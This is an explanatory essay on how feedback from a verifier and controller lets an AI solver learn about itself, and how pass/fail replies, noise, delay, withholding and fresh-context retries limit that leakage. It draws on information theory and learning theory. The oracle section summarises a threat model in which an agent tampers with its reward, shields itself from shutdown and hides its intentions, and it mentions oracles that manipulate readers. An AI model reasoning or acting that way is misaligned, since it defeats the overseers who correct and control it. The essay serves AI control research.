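# Limiting what an AI solver learns about itself from its verifier's feedback

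## The solver, the verifier, and what feedback gives away

Many AI systems solve hard problems by having a language model propose an answer and separate software check it. If the check fails, the model tries again. Programmers use this pattern for code, mathematicians use it for formal proofs, and AI companies use it to train models, with the result of the check as the reward. Some proposals for safer AI also use it to limit what the model knows about itself. They put the judging, retrying and stopping outside the model, so that it can stay unaware that it is a program, that it makes mistakes at a certain rate, and that something checks its work and can switch it off. But a model usually needs some feedback to improve on a failed answer, and nearly any feedback contains some information about the model.

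The arrangement has three parts. The solver is the model that proposes answers and ideally knows nothing about itself. The verifier is the program or model that checks a proposed answer. The controller is another program that decides whether to retry, how long the solver runs, and what text the solver sees.

Suppose the task is to write a program that reads a list of hotel bookings and prints every night with more guests than rooms. The verifier runs the solver's program on forty test lists. The controller allows at most eight attempts and stops any attempt that passes 20,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The solver's first program counts guests as present on the night after they check out, and eleven tests fail. The verifier returns a failing test with the expected and actual outputs, and the controller pastes this under the program and asks again. The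 second program handles departures correctly but crashes on an empty list. The third attempt gets sidetracked by time zones until the controller stops it and opens a fourth with a note that the last one ran too long. The solver's context window, the text it can take into account at one time, now holds two rejected programs, two error reports and a notice of a cutoff. Together they contain a fair amount of information about the solver, though none of them was written for that purpose.

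### Why anyone would want an ignorant solver

The idea grew out of older work on oracles. *Thinking inside the box* (2012) examined "Oracle AI", a system that acts on the world only by answering questions, and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. For example, an oracle might choose its answers for their effect on the reader. One later design has the oracle choose each answer as if nobody would read it. A more radical idea is to build an oracle that does not know it gives answers.

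What self-knowledge makes possible is clearest in the case of reward. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), consider an agent that has learned by reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. A simple agent just associates reward with doing the task. A cleverer one, which understands how its training works and how a computer implements it, may see that behind each past success a memory location received a high number. Writing to that location directly would then beat doing any task. People might switch such an agent off if they noticed, so it would also have reason to protect itself and hide its intentions until it could act safely. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a bear that performs tricks for fish until it is big enough to take the fish. Every step of this argument needs the agent to know something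 about its own situation, and an agent that lacked the knowledge could not reason its way along. (Their own remedy is an AI that is not an agent in the first place.)

In a July 2019 LessWrong forum post, *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed designing an AI to be ignorant of itself. The system would build a model of the world purely by prediction, learning to fill in masked pieces of data such as everything on the internet. Byrnes called such a system "self-unaware" if its world-model has no special entry for the system, any part of it or any consequence of it. If it ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it might know from news stories that an AI project was using that supercomputer, and still not conclude that the project was "me". To get a cure for cancer from it, ordinary software would search the world-model for the least improbable future in which somebody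 finds one, write the result to disk and stop. Byrnes thought that a system with no idea that it is a physical computation could not manipulate or deceive people, or try to preserve itself. He accepted that the design seemed incompatible with reinforcement learning, since a reinforcement learning agent has a special concept of its own actions.

A commenter objected that nobody knows how to build a self-unaware oracle. Knowing that you affect the world often helps you predict it, so a good enough predictor may form that concept without any prompting. The commenter thought two of Byrnes's three examples, a distant descendant of the language model GPT-2 and an algorithm like the human neocortex, could well become self-aware, and saw no way to tell in advance whether a given system would. The commenter agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe if somebody could build one.

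Byrnes conceded that his remaining example, an idealised predictor running on a hypercomputer, was not obvious either, and he restated his hope more weakly. In this version, a known algorithm searches a vast but finite space of predictive models for the one that best fits the internet. If this is done right, the chosen model might fail to connect its own processing with the world it describes, even where the connection is blatant. Byrnes candidly called the post brainstorming and said his definitions were not quite right, but he did not answer the objection.

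Another commenter suggested that it would be sufficient to have no feedback loops that include information about the system. The commenter thought a weaker condition might also suffice, but that even a practical approximation would be hard to achieve. The commenter had once worked at a company that scrubbed personal data to the European legal standard, and its staff later found that they could still narrow any customer down to about three people. Byrnes agreed that the condition would suffice and was hard to meet, but he preferred a different approach. He argued that to steer the world, a system needs both a record of its own operations in its world-model and knowledge of what those operations cause outside. He wanted to use computer security methods to keep the record out of the world-model, and leave the outside data alone.

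A solver with a verifier cannot meet that sufficient condition, because the verifier's feedback is meant to give the solver information about its own output. It remains unclear how little information the feedback can contain before the solver stops solving problems.

Byrnes himself moved on from self-unawareness within weeks. In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, from August 2019, he called it "entirely unnecessary" for a safe oracle and suspected that it would worsen the world-model, since it seems useful for a system to know how it came to believe something. He later added that he was no longer excited about the newer direction either. The same concern about self-unawareness applies to the hotel program, where a solver that cannot see its first mistake may well repeat it.

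The existing work closest to this proposal is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), from the safety research organisation LawZero and its collaborators. It describes a predictor whose training never uses the downstream effects of a prediction as reward. Separate scaffolding, under guardrails, supplies any agency the system needs, much as the controller does here. However, the safety argument depends more on what training rewards than on what the predictor knows about itself. The paper also warns that training for downstream outcomes can introduce goals that no designer specified, which is a problem for any solver that trains on test results.

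### What each signal reveals

In the hotel example, the solver can tell from the first rejection that its outputs are being judged, unlike those of a system that only continues a document.

A run of rejections suggests an error rate. Someone who starts by assuming every rate is equally likely and then sees four failures in four tries should put the chance of another failure at about five in six. Most of this is evidence about the hotel task, which may just be hard. Rejections across many unrelated tasks would reveal much more about the solver.

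Error messages show a solver its typical mistakes. The departure night and the empty list are both boundary cases, and two such reports are enough to suggest that the solver is careless at boundaries. Error messages also reveal how the verifier works. If a report includes an input and an expected output, the solver can tell that the verifier runs the program on examples.

A solver that is cut off can learn that there is a limit, roughly where it is, and that something outside the solver can stop it. If its second attempt finished at 14,000 tokens and its third was cut off at 20,000, a solver that can estimate the length of its own text can place the limit between the two. This already matters in practice because some deployed agents change how they work when they sense that they are nearing the end of their context window.

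A retry can reveal the verdict even without a feedback message. A controller that stops on success retries only after a failure, so a solver that sees the same request again below its own earlier program can infer that the program failed.

A solver trained on internet text already knows a good deal about language models, including that they make mistakes at boundaries, have context limits, and are often run in loops with tests. *Taken out of context* (2023) distinguishes such facts from self-locating knowledge. A man can know many facts about Brad Pitt without knowing that he is Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model could know how developers train and evaluate models of its type, and even how such a model might score well on a safety evaluation, but not use this knowledge because it doesn't know that it is one of them. A verifier's reply can reveal to the solver that these facts apply to it.

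The verifier's replies can also replace the solver's generic expectations with figures about itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) separates the two by asking models whether they would show various behaviours, with the questions worded so that the affirmative answer is sometimes "yes" and sometimes "no". How often models agree overall correlates strongly across models, so a model could guess its own rate from what models generally do. The gap between the two wordings barely correlates across models, so a model has to know something about itself to predict it. By this standard, a solver that learns its programs fail on empty lists more than other people's do has gained self-knowledge, while one that learns only that programs often fail on empty lists has not.

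### Context and weights

What the solver learns can end up in the context of one run or in its weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts and that carry over to every later run. The controller can read, edit or delete the context, but nobody can reliably do the same with a particular piece of knowledge in the weights.

Byrnes made this distinction in another August 2019 post, *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*. He defined an interactive environment as one in which a system's inputs depend on its earlier outputs or internal states, which exactly describes the solver's situation. To keep a system from learning through experience that it is in such an environment, he suggested inducing amnesia between each output and the resulting input. One variant puts a marker between the two and clears short-term memory there while keeping the weights. One could then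 check whether the system assigns probabilities as if the text before and after the marker were independent. He expected this to be messier than it sounds, but workable. He thought it would be much harder to keep a system from working out its situation by abstract reasoning from general knowledge of how people use AI.

Knowledge also gets into the weights through training, even if the solver never reads its score. In training with an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer was right, the solver makes many attempts, the verifier scores them, and the training procedure shifts the weights to make successful outputs more likely. If every attempt that hits the 20,000-token limit scores zero, training favours attempts that finish sooner, and the solver comes to deliberate more briefly without reading about the limit. A commenter on the self-unaware oracle made a similar point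 using evolution, which has no self-awareness but still produces behaviour that looks like self-preservation.

It is less clear whether a trained habit of this sort amounts to self-knowledge, and the experimental evidence is mixed. Earlier work found that models can describe behaviours they acquired in fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples) without being trained to describe themselves. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) shows that a rank-1 LoRA adapter, about the smallest add-on with which one can fine-tune a model, is enough to produce this ability, and that adding a single direction to the model's internal activity reproduces the full effect. The self-awareness was specific to its domain, so it does not amount to a general sense of self.

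*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) found nearly the reverse in models that learned to leave certain ingredients out. Fine-tuning on examples raised compliance from 4% to 90% but lowered the models' score for explicitly reporting the constraint from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. Training by reward reached the same compliance and lowered the score to 0.07. The loss was specific to listing the constraints on request, as the models' verbal self-reports still predicted their behaviour better than a probe of their internal activity did. A solver might therefore respect a time limit but be unable to state it, so asking the solver would be a poor test of what its weights contain.

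### Five ways to narrow the loop

Five measures could reduce leakage, meaning the self-knowledge that a solver can draw from replies, retries and cutoffs.

- Giving less detail: the verifier sends pass/fail feedback, which contains only the verdict, in place of detailed feedback such as an error message, a failing test or a diagnosis.
- Adding noise: the controller alters a verdict or score at random before the solver sees it, for example by flipping one verdict in ten. The result is a noised score.
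- Delaying: the solver gets a delayed score, which arrives only once the attempt, the session or a whole batch of tasks has ended.
- Withholding: the solver gets no reply, and only the controller uses the verdict, perhaps to pick one program out of eight. With time limits this becomes hidden truncation, in which the controller stops the solver at a limit it does not know about and keeps the stop out of both its context and its training.
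- Wiping memory: the controller makes a fresh-context retry, a new attempt from the original prompt with no trace of earlier ones.

These measures affect context and weights differently. Retrying in a fresh context clears the context but leaves the weights unchanged. Pass/fail replies keep error messages out of the context but don't change training if the reward was already pass/fail. Noise and delay can apply to the text the solver reads, to the reward that adjusts its weights, or to both. If a developer withholds every verdict from the context but trains on those verdicts, information from them can still reach the solver through its weights.

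Few researchers have tested any of this as a way to keep a solver ignorant of itself, so most of the evidence comes from work with other aims. Learning theorists study how much noisy and late rewards slow learning, and engineers compare kinds of feedback to see which gets more programs through the tests. They measure how much a restriction reduces performance and have no reason to ask what the solver learned about itself. Research on self-knowledge, like the experiments on fine-tuned models above, measures what a model can report or predict about itself, usually without a verifier or a count of solved problems. Figures for self-knowledge and for lost performance therefore seldom come from the same model on the same tasks.

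## How much a restricted reply can reveal

The most a solver can learn from a reply can be calculated without an experiment, by counting the different replies it could have received. If it would have received the same text whatever happened, it learns nothing about what happened. If it could have received any of sixteen texts, it learns at most four bits, because four yes-or-no questions are enough to pick one item out of sixteen. The rule comes from computer security, where *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) applies it to programs that handle secrets. Such a program can leak at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes that an observer can tell apart.

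### Counting the histories

If a controller stops at the first acceptance and allows at most T tries, a run can end in acceptance on any of the T tries or in T rejections. That makes T + 1 possible histories, so pass/fail feedback can convey at most log2(T + 1) bits over the whole run. With 15 tries, the limit is 4 bits. The controller in the hotel example allows eight tries, so its limit is about 3.2 bits.

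The stopping rule accounts for much of this. A controller that always requested 15 programs and reported a verdict on each could produce any sequence of 15 passes and failures, so the ceiling would be 15 bits.

If the verifier attaches one of 32 error messages to every rejection, a run that succeeds after three rejections can contain 32 × 32 × 32 different sequences of messages, and a run that fails 15 times can contain 32 to the 15th power. Adding up all the cases gives about 2 to the 75th power, so the ceiling rises from 4 bits to about 75, with each rejection contributing roughly five bits. A report that quotes a failing test with its expected and actual outputs can take vastly more than 32 forms.

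The solver usually learns much less on average than the ceiling allows, because some histories are much more likely than others. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the history of a run of up to 15 attempts carries about half a bit on average, since most runs end after the first attempt. If the probability is 0.5, the history carries about two bits. The solver also doesn't normally see the end of the history. When it starts its fifth attempt, it can tell that the first four failed, but the acceptance that ends the run may go only to the controller.

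The ceiling also applies only to a single run. If the solver's context carries over from one task to the next, a thousand tasks with 15 tries each could convey up to 4,000 bits, which is plenty for a good estimate of an error rate.

A fresh-context retry reduces the count to one if the controller sends exactly the same prompt on every try. The solver then reads the same text whether it has failed zero times or fourteen, so within a run the prompts convey nothing about earlier tries, and the logarithm of 1 is accordingly 0. The prompts must be identical in every respect. An attempt counter, a later timestamp or a half-finished file in the working directory would each invalidate this argument, as would an update to the weights between tries.

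Such a solver could still guess from general knowledge. If it knew that controllers retry until something works, and that a task like this takes ten attempts on average, it could work out that nine calls in ten are retries. But it would make the same guess on its first attempt, so the guess doesn't depend on feedback.

### Flipping verdicts at random

Noise still gives the solver a message but makes it unreliable. Suppose the solver's true success rate is p and the controller flips each verdict with probability f. The solver reads "accepted" if it succeeds and the controller leaves the verdict alone, which has probability p(1 − f), or if it fails and the controller flips the verdict, which has probability (1 − p)f. These sum to f + (1 − 2f)p. With f = 0.25, a solver that succeeds 80% of the time reads "accepted" 65% of the time.

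A solver that knows f can reverse this by subtracting f from the observed rate and dividing by 1 − 2f. With f = 0.25, the division doubles the chance error in the observed rate. When p is near 0.5, the observed rate is also near 0.5 and has the same chance error as it would without noise, so the error in the final estimate is twice what it would be without noise. Chance error shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations, so the solver needs four times as many observations to make up for the doubling.

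Survey statisticians have used this arithmetic since 1965, when Warner's *Randomized Response* proposed it as a way to ask people embarrassing questions. Each person consults a spinner that the interviewer cannot see and gives an answer that is true only with a known probability. The interviewer learns little about any one person but can still estimate the proportion of the population whose true answer is yes. In Warner's example, answers are true with probability 0.75 and the true proportion is one half. Estimating that proportion with a standard deviation of 0.05 then takes about 400 people, compared with about 100 if everyone told the truth. If the spinner makes true and false answers equally likely, the answers carry no information.

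The factor of four holds only near p = 0.5. The same formula gives larger factors for a solver that usually succeeds, because its few real failures are hard to pick out among the false ones.

| Chance of a flip (f) | Most that one verdict can convey | Extra observations needed at p = 0.5 | Extra observations needed at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | none | none |
| 0.1 | 0.53 bits | 1.6 times as many | 2.6 times as many |
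| 0.25 | 0.19 bits | 4 times as many | 9.3 times as many |
| 0.4 | 0.03 bits | 25 times as many | 68 times as many |

With f = 0.25, a solver that succeeds 99 times in 100 needs about 77 times as many verdicts to learn its rate equally well as it would without noise. This delays the solver considerably, but one with a long enough memory will still learn its rate. If the controller draws fresh noise every time the solver resubmits the same program, the solver can usually recover the true verdict by submitting the program twenty times and taking the majority. The controller can prevent this by drawing the noise once per program and repeating the result.

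The controller could also keep f secret. Suppose the solver reads acceptances 60% of the time and knows only that f is below one half. Its true success rate could be 60% with f = 0, 70% with f = 0.25, or 100% with f = 0.4. These all fit the evidence equally well, however much data the solver collects, so it can tell that its true rate is above one half but not what the rate is.

The solver can still learn how task types rank. Since 1 − 2f is positive, a higher true rate always produces a higher observed rate, so a solver that does worse on date arithmetic than on sorting will still see more rejections for dates. It can also compare the gaps between task types, because the noise shrinks every gap by the same factor. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) reports a related result for training on corrupted labels. A learner can optimise the chance that a random positive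 example scores above a random negative one, which is a measure of ranking quality, without knowing how often the labels are wrong. The known method for minimising the plain error rate needs those figures.

A separate secret f for each task type would scramble the ranking. For example, a type with a true rate of 90% and f = 0.4 shows 58% acceptances, while one with a true rate of 70% and f = 0.1 shows 66%. It seems a clumsy measure, though, as somebody has to decide in advance what the types are. (The effect of flipped verdicts on training is a separate matter, and learning theorists have studied it in detail.)

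### Being asked again

All of this assumes that the message is the solver's only evidence about the verdict. If the loop continues only after true rejections, a request to try again also reveals the verdict. A solver that reads "accepted" and is then asked to try again can ignore the message and conclude that it was rejected, so no amount of noise in the message would hide the verdict.

*Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, by Askarov, Hunt and colleagues, describes a security flaw of the same kind. A program prints 0, 1, 2 and so on, and falls into a silent endless loop when it reaches a secret number. Each printed number is predictable, but the point where the printing stops reveals the secret. An observer who watches for t outputs can distinguish up to t + 1 cases, the same as for a retry loop with t tries. In the paper's test, a 32-bit number leaked in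 under six seconds. Standard tools for finding leaks accepted such programs as secure, and the usual informal defence was that whether a program finishes can reveal only one bit.

A message can convey a verdict even if its wording never changes. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes training in which the only feedback is a fixed phrase such as "Let's try again", sent after wrong answers. The solver learns from the phrase only that its answer was wrong, but this was enough to improve accuracy over several turns by up to 14%.

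The decision to continue can also improve results even if the solver infers nothing from it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to review their answers and answer again, for at most two rounds. When the researchers used the correct answers to decide when to stop, GPT-3.5's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. When the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, accuracy fell to 74.7%. The difference was larger on a multiple-choice test of common sense, where accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% when the correct answers determined when to stop and fell to 41.8% when the model decided for itself. The stopping rule protected correct answers from revision. These models are old and the size of the effect has surely changed, but any loop that stops on success benefits from the verifier's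 verdict, whatever its messages contain.

Noise matters only if it affects what the controller does next. The controller could act on the flipped verdict, stopping after some failures and continuing after some successes. If each try succeeds half the time and verdicts are flipped with probability f = 0.1, the false stops leave about one task in eleven unsolved that 15 tries with accurate verdicts would almost certainly have solved.

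Adding only false continuations sacrifices fewer solved problems. The controller always retries after a failure. After a success, it keeps the accepted program without telling the solver and asks again with probability r. A solver that succeeds half the time should then respond to another request by putting the chance that it failed at 1/(1 + r). That is 100% if r is 0, 80% if r is 0.25, and 50% if r is 1, when the solver learns nothing from being asked again. But r = 1 means running all 15 tries on every task, while an ordinary loop would average about two, so it takes more than seven times as much computation.

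Cryptographers faced the same trade-off with response time. Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996) showed that an attacker can recover an entire secret key by measuring how long a computer takes to respond, since some steps run only when a particular bit of the key is 1. Making every response take as long as the slowest would help, but it is slow and hard to get exactly right. Adding random delays only increases the number of measurements the attacker needs, roughly as the square of the noise. In Kocher's example, an attack that needs 1,000 timings needs ten million once the delays vary a hundred times as much as the original signal did. Similarly, a verifier that stops at the first failing test replies sooner to worse programs. A language model can't sense the wait directly, but it can read timestamps, and an agent with a command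 line can check the time.

### Reporting a score many times over

Statisticians have developed better designs for a related problem, in which an analyst tests one model after another against the same held-out data. Each score reveals a little about those data, and an analyst who keeps whatever scores well ends up fitting their noise. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated this with randomly assigned labels, so that no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Their analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 attributes. She used the held-out examples both to help choose 500 attributes and to score the resulting classifier, which gave a reported accuracy of over 63%.

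Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls the analyst's access to the held-out data. The analyst asks for a quantity, such as a model's accuracy, and the algorithm computes it on both the training data, which the analyst already has, and the held-out data.

- If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, which the algorithm blurs with random noise, the analyst gets the training figure back. She could have calculated that herself, so all she learns is that it holds up.
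- If they differ by more, she gets the held-out figure with noise added, and the algorithm deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out it stops answering.

While the budget lasts, every answer is very likely to be within a chosen tolerance of the truth. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number that use up budget grows more slowly than the square of that size. In the simulation, Thresholdout's figures were off by up to 0.04, the threshold the researchers had chosen, and the overfitting disappeared. Later work treats the budget as the method's main limitation. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the method can handle only quadratically many bad hypotheses, and offers a different design for confirming findings before publication.

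A second algorithm from Dwork and colleagues, SparseValidate, replies with a single bit and uses no noise. Its guarantee rests on the same counting argument. If all the replies so far fit into k bits, they can lead the analyst to at most 2^k different next questions. So if a failure has probability β for a question fixed in advance, it has probability at most 2^k × β for a question chosen using the replies. The algorithm keeps k small by limiting how many replies can be a 1. In a retry loop, a 1 means acceptance and the limit is one, which gives T + 1 histories as before.

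Brief replies limit what the solver learns about itself, and they also make it harder to fit a program to the tests. Suppose the tests are a random sample, and a particular wrong program written without feedback has a one-in-a-million chance of passing them all. Four bits of pass/fail replies can raise that chance to at most 16 in a million, because each bit can at most double it. After 75 bits of error messages, the bound is far above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

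The other design is for competitions in which teams submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Blum and Hardt (2015) propose in *The Ladder* that the leaderboard show a team a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeat the old score. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the margin is 0.01, the displayed score can change only about a hundred times, however many entries the team submits. Everything the team saw can be recorded by listing when the score changed and each new value. For 1,000 submissions, this record takes about 1,900 bits by Blum and Hardt's formula, whereas 1,000 scores reported to five decimal places could take up to 16,600.

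By counting these records, they prove that the error in the displayed best score grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions. On an ordinary leaderboard, like the one the competition company Kaggle used, the error can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Blum and Hardt demonstrated the difference with an attack that requires no skill. The attacker submits random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. On the ordinary leaderboard, the combined entry seemed much better than chance, although it did no better than chance on fresh data. The Ladder's score stayed within the range that luck would explain. Rerunning a real Kaggle contest of 1,785 valid submissions with the Ladder gave nearly the same ranking, so honest competitors lost very little.

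The Ladder and Thresholdout both protect the test data so that reported scores are accurate. Neither was meant to keep anybody ignorant of their own ability. A solver behind the Ladder would know how good its best program is to within the margin, but not how bad its other programs were, because a program that is slightly better than the best, identical to it or much worse gets the same reply. A controller could also borrow Thresholdout's budget by allowing a fixed number of informative replies and then stopping, though the solver may notice that they have stopped.

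The Ladder assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same problem should arise if a controller runs fifty copies of a solver side by side and lets them share notes.

### When a few bits are enough

The strongest guarantees apply to long, random secrets. Askarov and colleagues show that if the secret is a uniformly random number of N bits, observing t outputs raises the chance of guessing it by at most t divided by 2 to the power N, which is negligible for a 128-bit encryption key. But the facts a solver might learn about itself have far fewer possible values. An error rate to the nearest tenth has eleven, or about 3.5 bits, and whether something is checking its work has only two.

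How much a reply is worth depends heavily on what the solver believed beforehand. In *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues use a measure of capacity that limits the factor by which an observation can multiply the chance of a correct guess, whatever the observer knew to begin with. A capacity of ten bits allows a factor of up to 1,024. They imagine a database of 1,000 random ten-bit passwords and a leak that reveals one of them. This ten-bit leak raises the chance of guessing the whole database from 2^−10,000 to 2^−9,990, which is still negligible, but it raises the chance of correctly naming some user's password from about one in a thousand to certainty.

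By the same rule, the 4 bits from a 15-try loop can multiply the chance of a correct guess by at most 16. An encryption key would still be safe. But if the solver already gave the correct account of its situation a 1 in 16 chance, the same 4 bits could in principle make it certain of that account.

How much a one-bit reply reveals depends on the question and on what the observer already suspects. *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) compares a password check with a step of binary search. Both return a yes or a no, but "wrong password" rules out one candidate among billions, while the search step rules out half of them. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* calculates that checking a random 64-bit password leaks a few billionths of a billionth of a bit, but that the same check leaks a full bit if the observer already gave the guessed password an even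 chance of being right. A solver that has read about models in test loops is much closer to the second case, and a single reply may be enough for it to tell whether it is in such a loop.

The count of histories also assumes that the solver knows it is in a checking loop, so it measures only what the solver learns about how the run went. Feedback can also reveal that the loop exists. If a solver gives a 10% chance to being in a checking loop and 90% to continuing some ordinary document, and the words "Rejected, try again" are fifty times more likely in the loop, reading them once raises the 10% to about 85%. log2(T + 1) does not include this information. A fresh-context retry conveys zero bits about earlier tries, but it could reveal just as much about the loop's existence if its prompt mentions hidden tests.

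Replies about the solver's programs can also reveal information about the solver itself. Alvim and colleagues also show that when an observer knows of correlations between what a channel reports on and some other secret, the leak about the other secret still cannot exceed the channel's capacity. So 4 bits about a hotel program can't reveal 5 bits about the solver, but the theorem allows all 4 to be about the solver.

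The bounds are more useful for details the solver could not have learned in pretraining, such as its tendency to mishandle departure dates more often than other models do. Learning a long list of such peculiarities takes many bits, and the solver can't get that many from a controller that sends only verdicts and wipes the context between tasks. Pass/fail feedback should therefore conceal a solver's particular weaknesses much better than it conceals what kind of system the solver is.

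## What learning theory says about noisy, late and missing rewards

A solver often trains on the same verifier replies that let it learn about itself, so restricting those replies also slows its training. Theorists have worked out much about how large this slowdown is, although they mostly had sensors, adverts and robots in mind.

### Noisy rewards

Suppose training gives the solver a reward of 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, and the controller flips each verdict with probability f. As with the verdicts the solver reads, a better method still scores higher on average as long as f is below one half, but its lead is multiplied by 1 − 2f. The best policy (rule for choosing what to do) therefore stays the same, but the solver needs roughly 1/(1 − 2f)² times as many attempts to find it.

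Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, showed how to correct noisy rewards so that they are right on average. If the verifier gives the wrong verdict with probability f, their method replaces the reward for "accepted" with (1 − f)/(1 − 2f) and the reward for "rejected" with −f/(1 − 2f). If f = 0.25, these are 1.5 and −0.5, so a true success earns 0.75 × 1.5 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 1 on average and a true failure earns 0. Wang and colleagues proved that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action leads to, still finds the best policy with these rewards. For a version of Q-learning that works in phases, they also proved that the number of samples needed grows by a factor of at most about 1/(1 − 2f)².

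The correction matters when rewards add up over several attempts. A controller might allow 15 tries, stop only on a true success, and reward the solver based on each reported verdict, flipped or not. With f = 0.25, a solver that succeeds on its first try would receive 0.75 on average, while one that fails all 15 times would receive 15 × 0.25 = 3.75. Training on the raw verdicts would therefore teach the solver to fail. With the corrected rewards, success receives 1 on average and failure receives 0, however many times the solver fails.

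A solver with a success rate near 50% also takes 1/(1 − 2f)² times as long to learn that rate. Noise therefore slows learning about both the task and the self, and no choice of f blocks only one of them. The solver may well learn its success rate before it learns the task. Estimating a rate near 50% with a standard error of ten percentage points takes 25 accurate verdicts, 100 verdicts at f = 0.25, or 625 at f = 0.4, and a training run can easily use many thousands. Experiments would have to show whether a language model actually forms such an estimate during training. Adding noise only to the text the solver reads would require no extra training samples, but the accurate verdicts would still affect the weights.

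Many developers train language models with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples a group of answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed how this works with a noisy verifier. If b is the probability that the model gives a bad answer, their equation for its change over training is

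db/dt = −η × (J/σ) × b²(1 − b)²

where η is the learning rate, σ is the standard deviation of the reported rewards, and J is 1 minus the rate of false acceptances minus the rate of false rejections. For symmetric flips, J is 1 − 2f. If J is positive, b falls towards zero however noisy the verdicts are. If J is zero the model drifts, and if J is negative it gets steadily worse. Rad and colleagues summarise the case of positive J as "rate, not fate".

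The slowdown grows as b shrinks. Once bad answers are rare, b falls as the inverse square of training time with an accurate verifier, but only as the inverse of training time with a verifier that rejects some correct answers. Reducing b another hundredfold then takes about 10 times as much training with the accurate verifier and about 100 times as much with the other.

Experiments partly agree with the theory. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model with eight billion parameters on Python problems. Its average score stayed within one percentage point of the noise-free run at the noise rates they tested up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%, though their confidence intervals allow larger losses. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that random errors mostly slow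 learning, but also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed. In one of those studies, a Qwen model trained with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without noise. A Llama model in the same study collapsed at 30% flips, where J is still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a similar spread when some of the correct answers used in training were replaced with the model's own most common wrong ones. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers corrupted, while Llama in those subjects, and Qwen on graph problems, did worse once corruption reached 50%. A developer can't calculate a safe value of f from the formula and would have to test it on the model in question.

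*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that the reassuring results assume random flips, while most verifiers in use are fixed rules that make the same mistake every time. This is a good reason not to rely on a carelessly designed verifier. But a controller that adds noise on purpose can make that noise random, as long as the flips don't depend on anything the solver can influence. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the word "python" triggered false acceptances, and accuracy after training was 0.6% instead of 85.6%.

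This requirement conflicts with the defence against resubmitted programs, which is to draw the noise once per program. A wrong program with a lucky draw then passes every time, and repeated training on the same task could reinforce it.

### Late rewards

Most of the theory of delayed rewards concerns bandit problems, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts, plays one per round, and sees only what that machine pays. For the solver, each machine is a method of solving a problem and the payout is the verifier's verdict. Theorists measure a learner by its regret, the reward it would have earned by always using the best method minus what it earned.

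Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, proved that delay adds a limited amount to the regret if each method has a fixed success rate. Their general algorithm stores late verdicts in a separate queue for each method and passes them one at a time to an ordinary bandit algorithm. When the bandit algorithm selects a method whose queue is empty, the learner keeps using that method until a verdict on it arrives. The bandit algorithm therefore runs as it would without delay, and the only added regret comes from the extra use of worse methods while verdicts are outstanding.

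They also adapted a well-known algorithm called UCB1, which picks the method with the highest average so far plus a bonus for methods it has rarely tried. After n attempts, each method whose success rate is Δ below the best adds at most

(8 ln n)/Δ + 3.5Δ + ΔG

to the expected regret. G is the expected peak number of outstanding verdicts for that method, and it can't exceed the longest delay.

Suppose a solver has two methods for writing programs like the hotel one, with success rates of 70% and 50%, and makes 10,000 attempts. With a gap of 0.2 and immediate verdicts, the limit is 8 × 9.21/0.2 + 0.7, or about 369 lost successes out of the 7,000 it could expect from the better method. If every verdict arrives 100 attempts late, the limit rises by only 0.2 × 100 = 20. Flipping a quarter of the verdicts has a much larger effect, because it shrinks the apparent gap to 0.1, and the solver may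 then use the worse method four times as often before it can tell which is better.

| Verdicts | Most successes lost in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| Accurate and immediate | 369 |
| Accurate, 100 attempts late | 389 |
| A quarter flipped, immediate | 1,474 |
| A quarter flipped, 100 attempts late | 1,494 |

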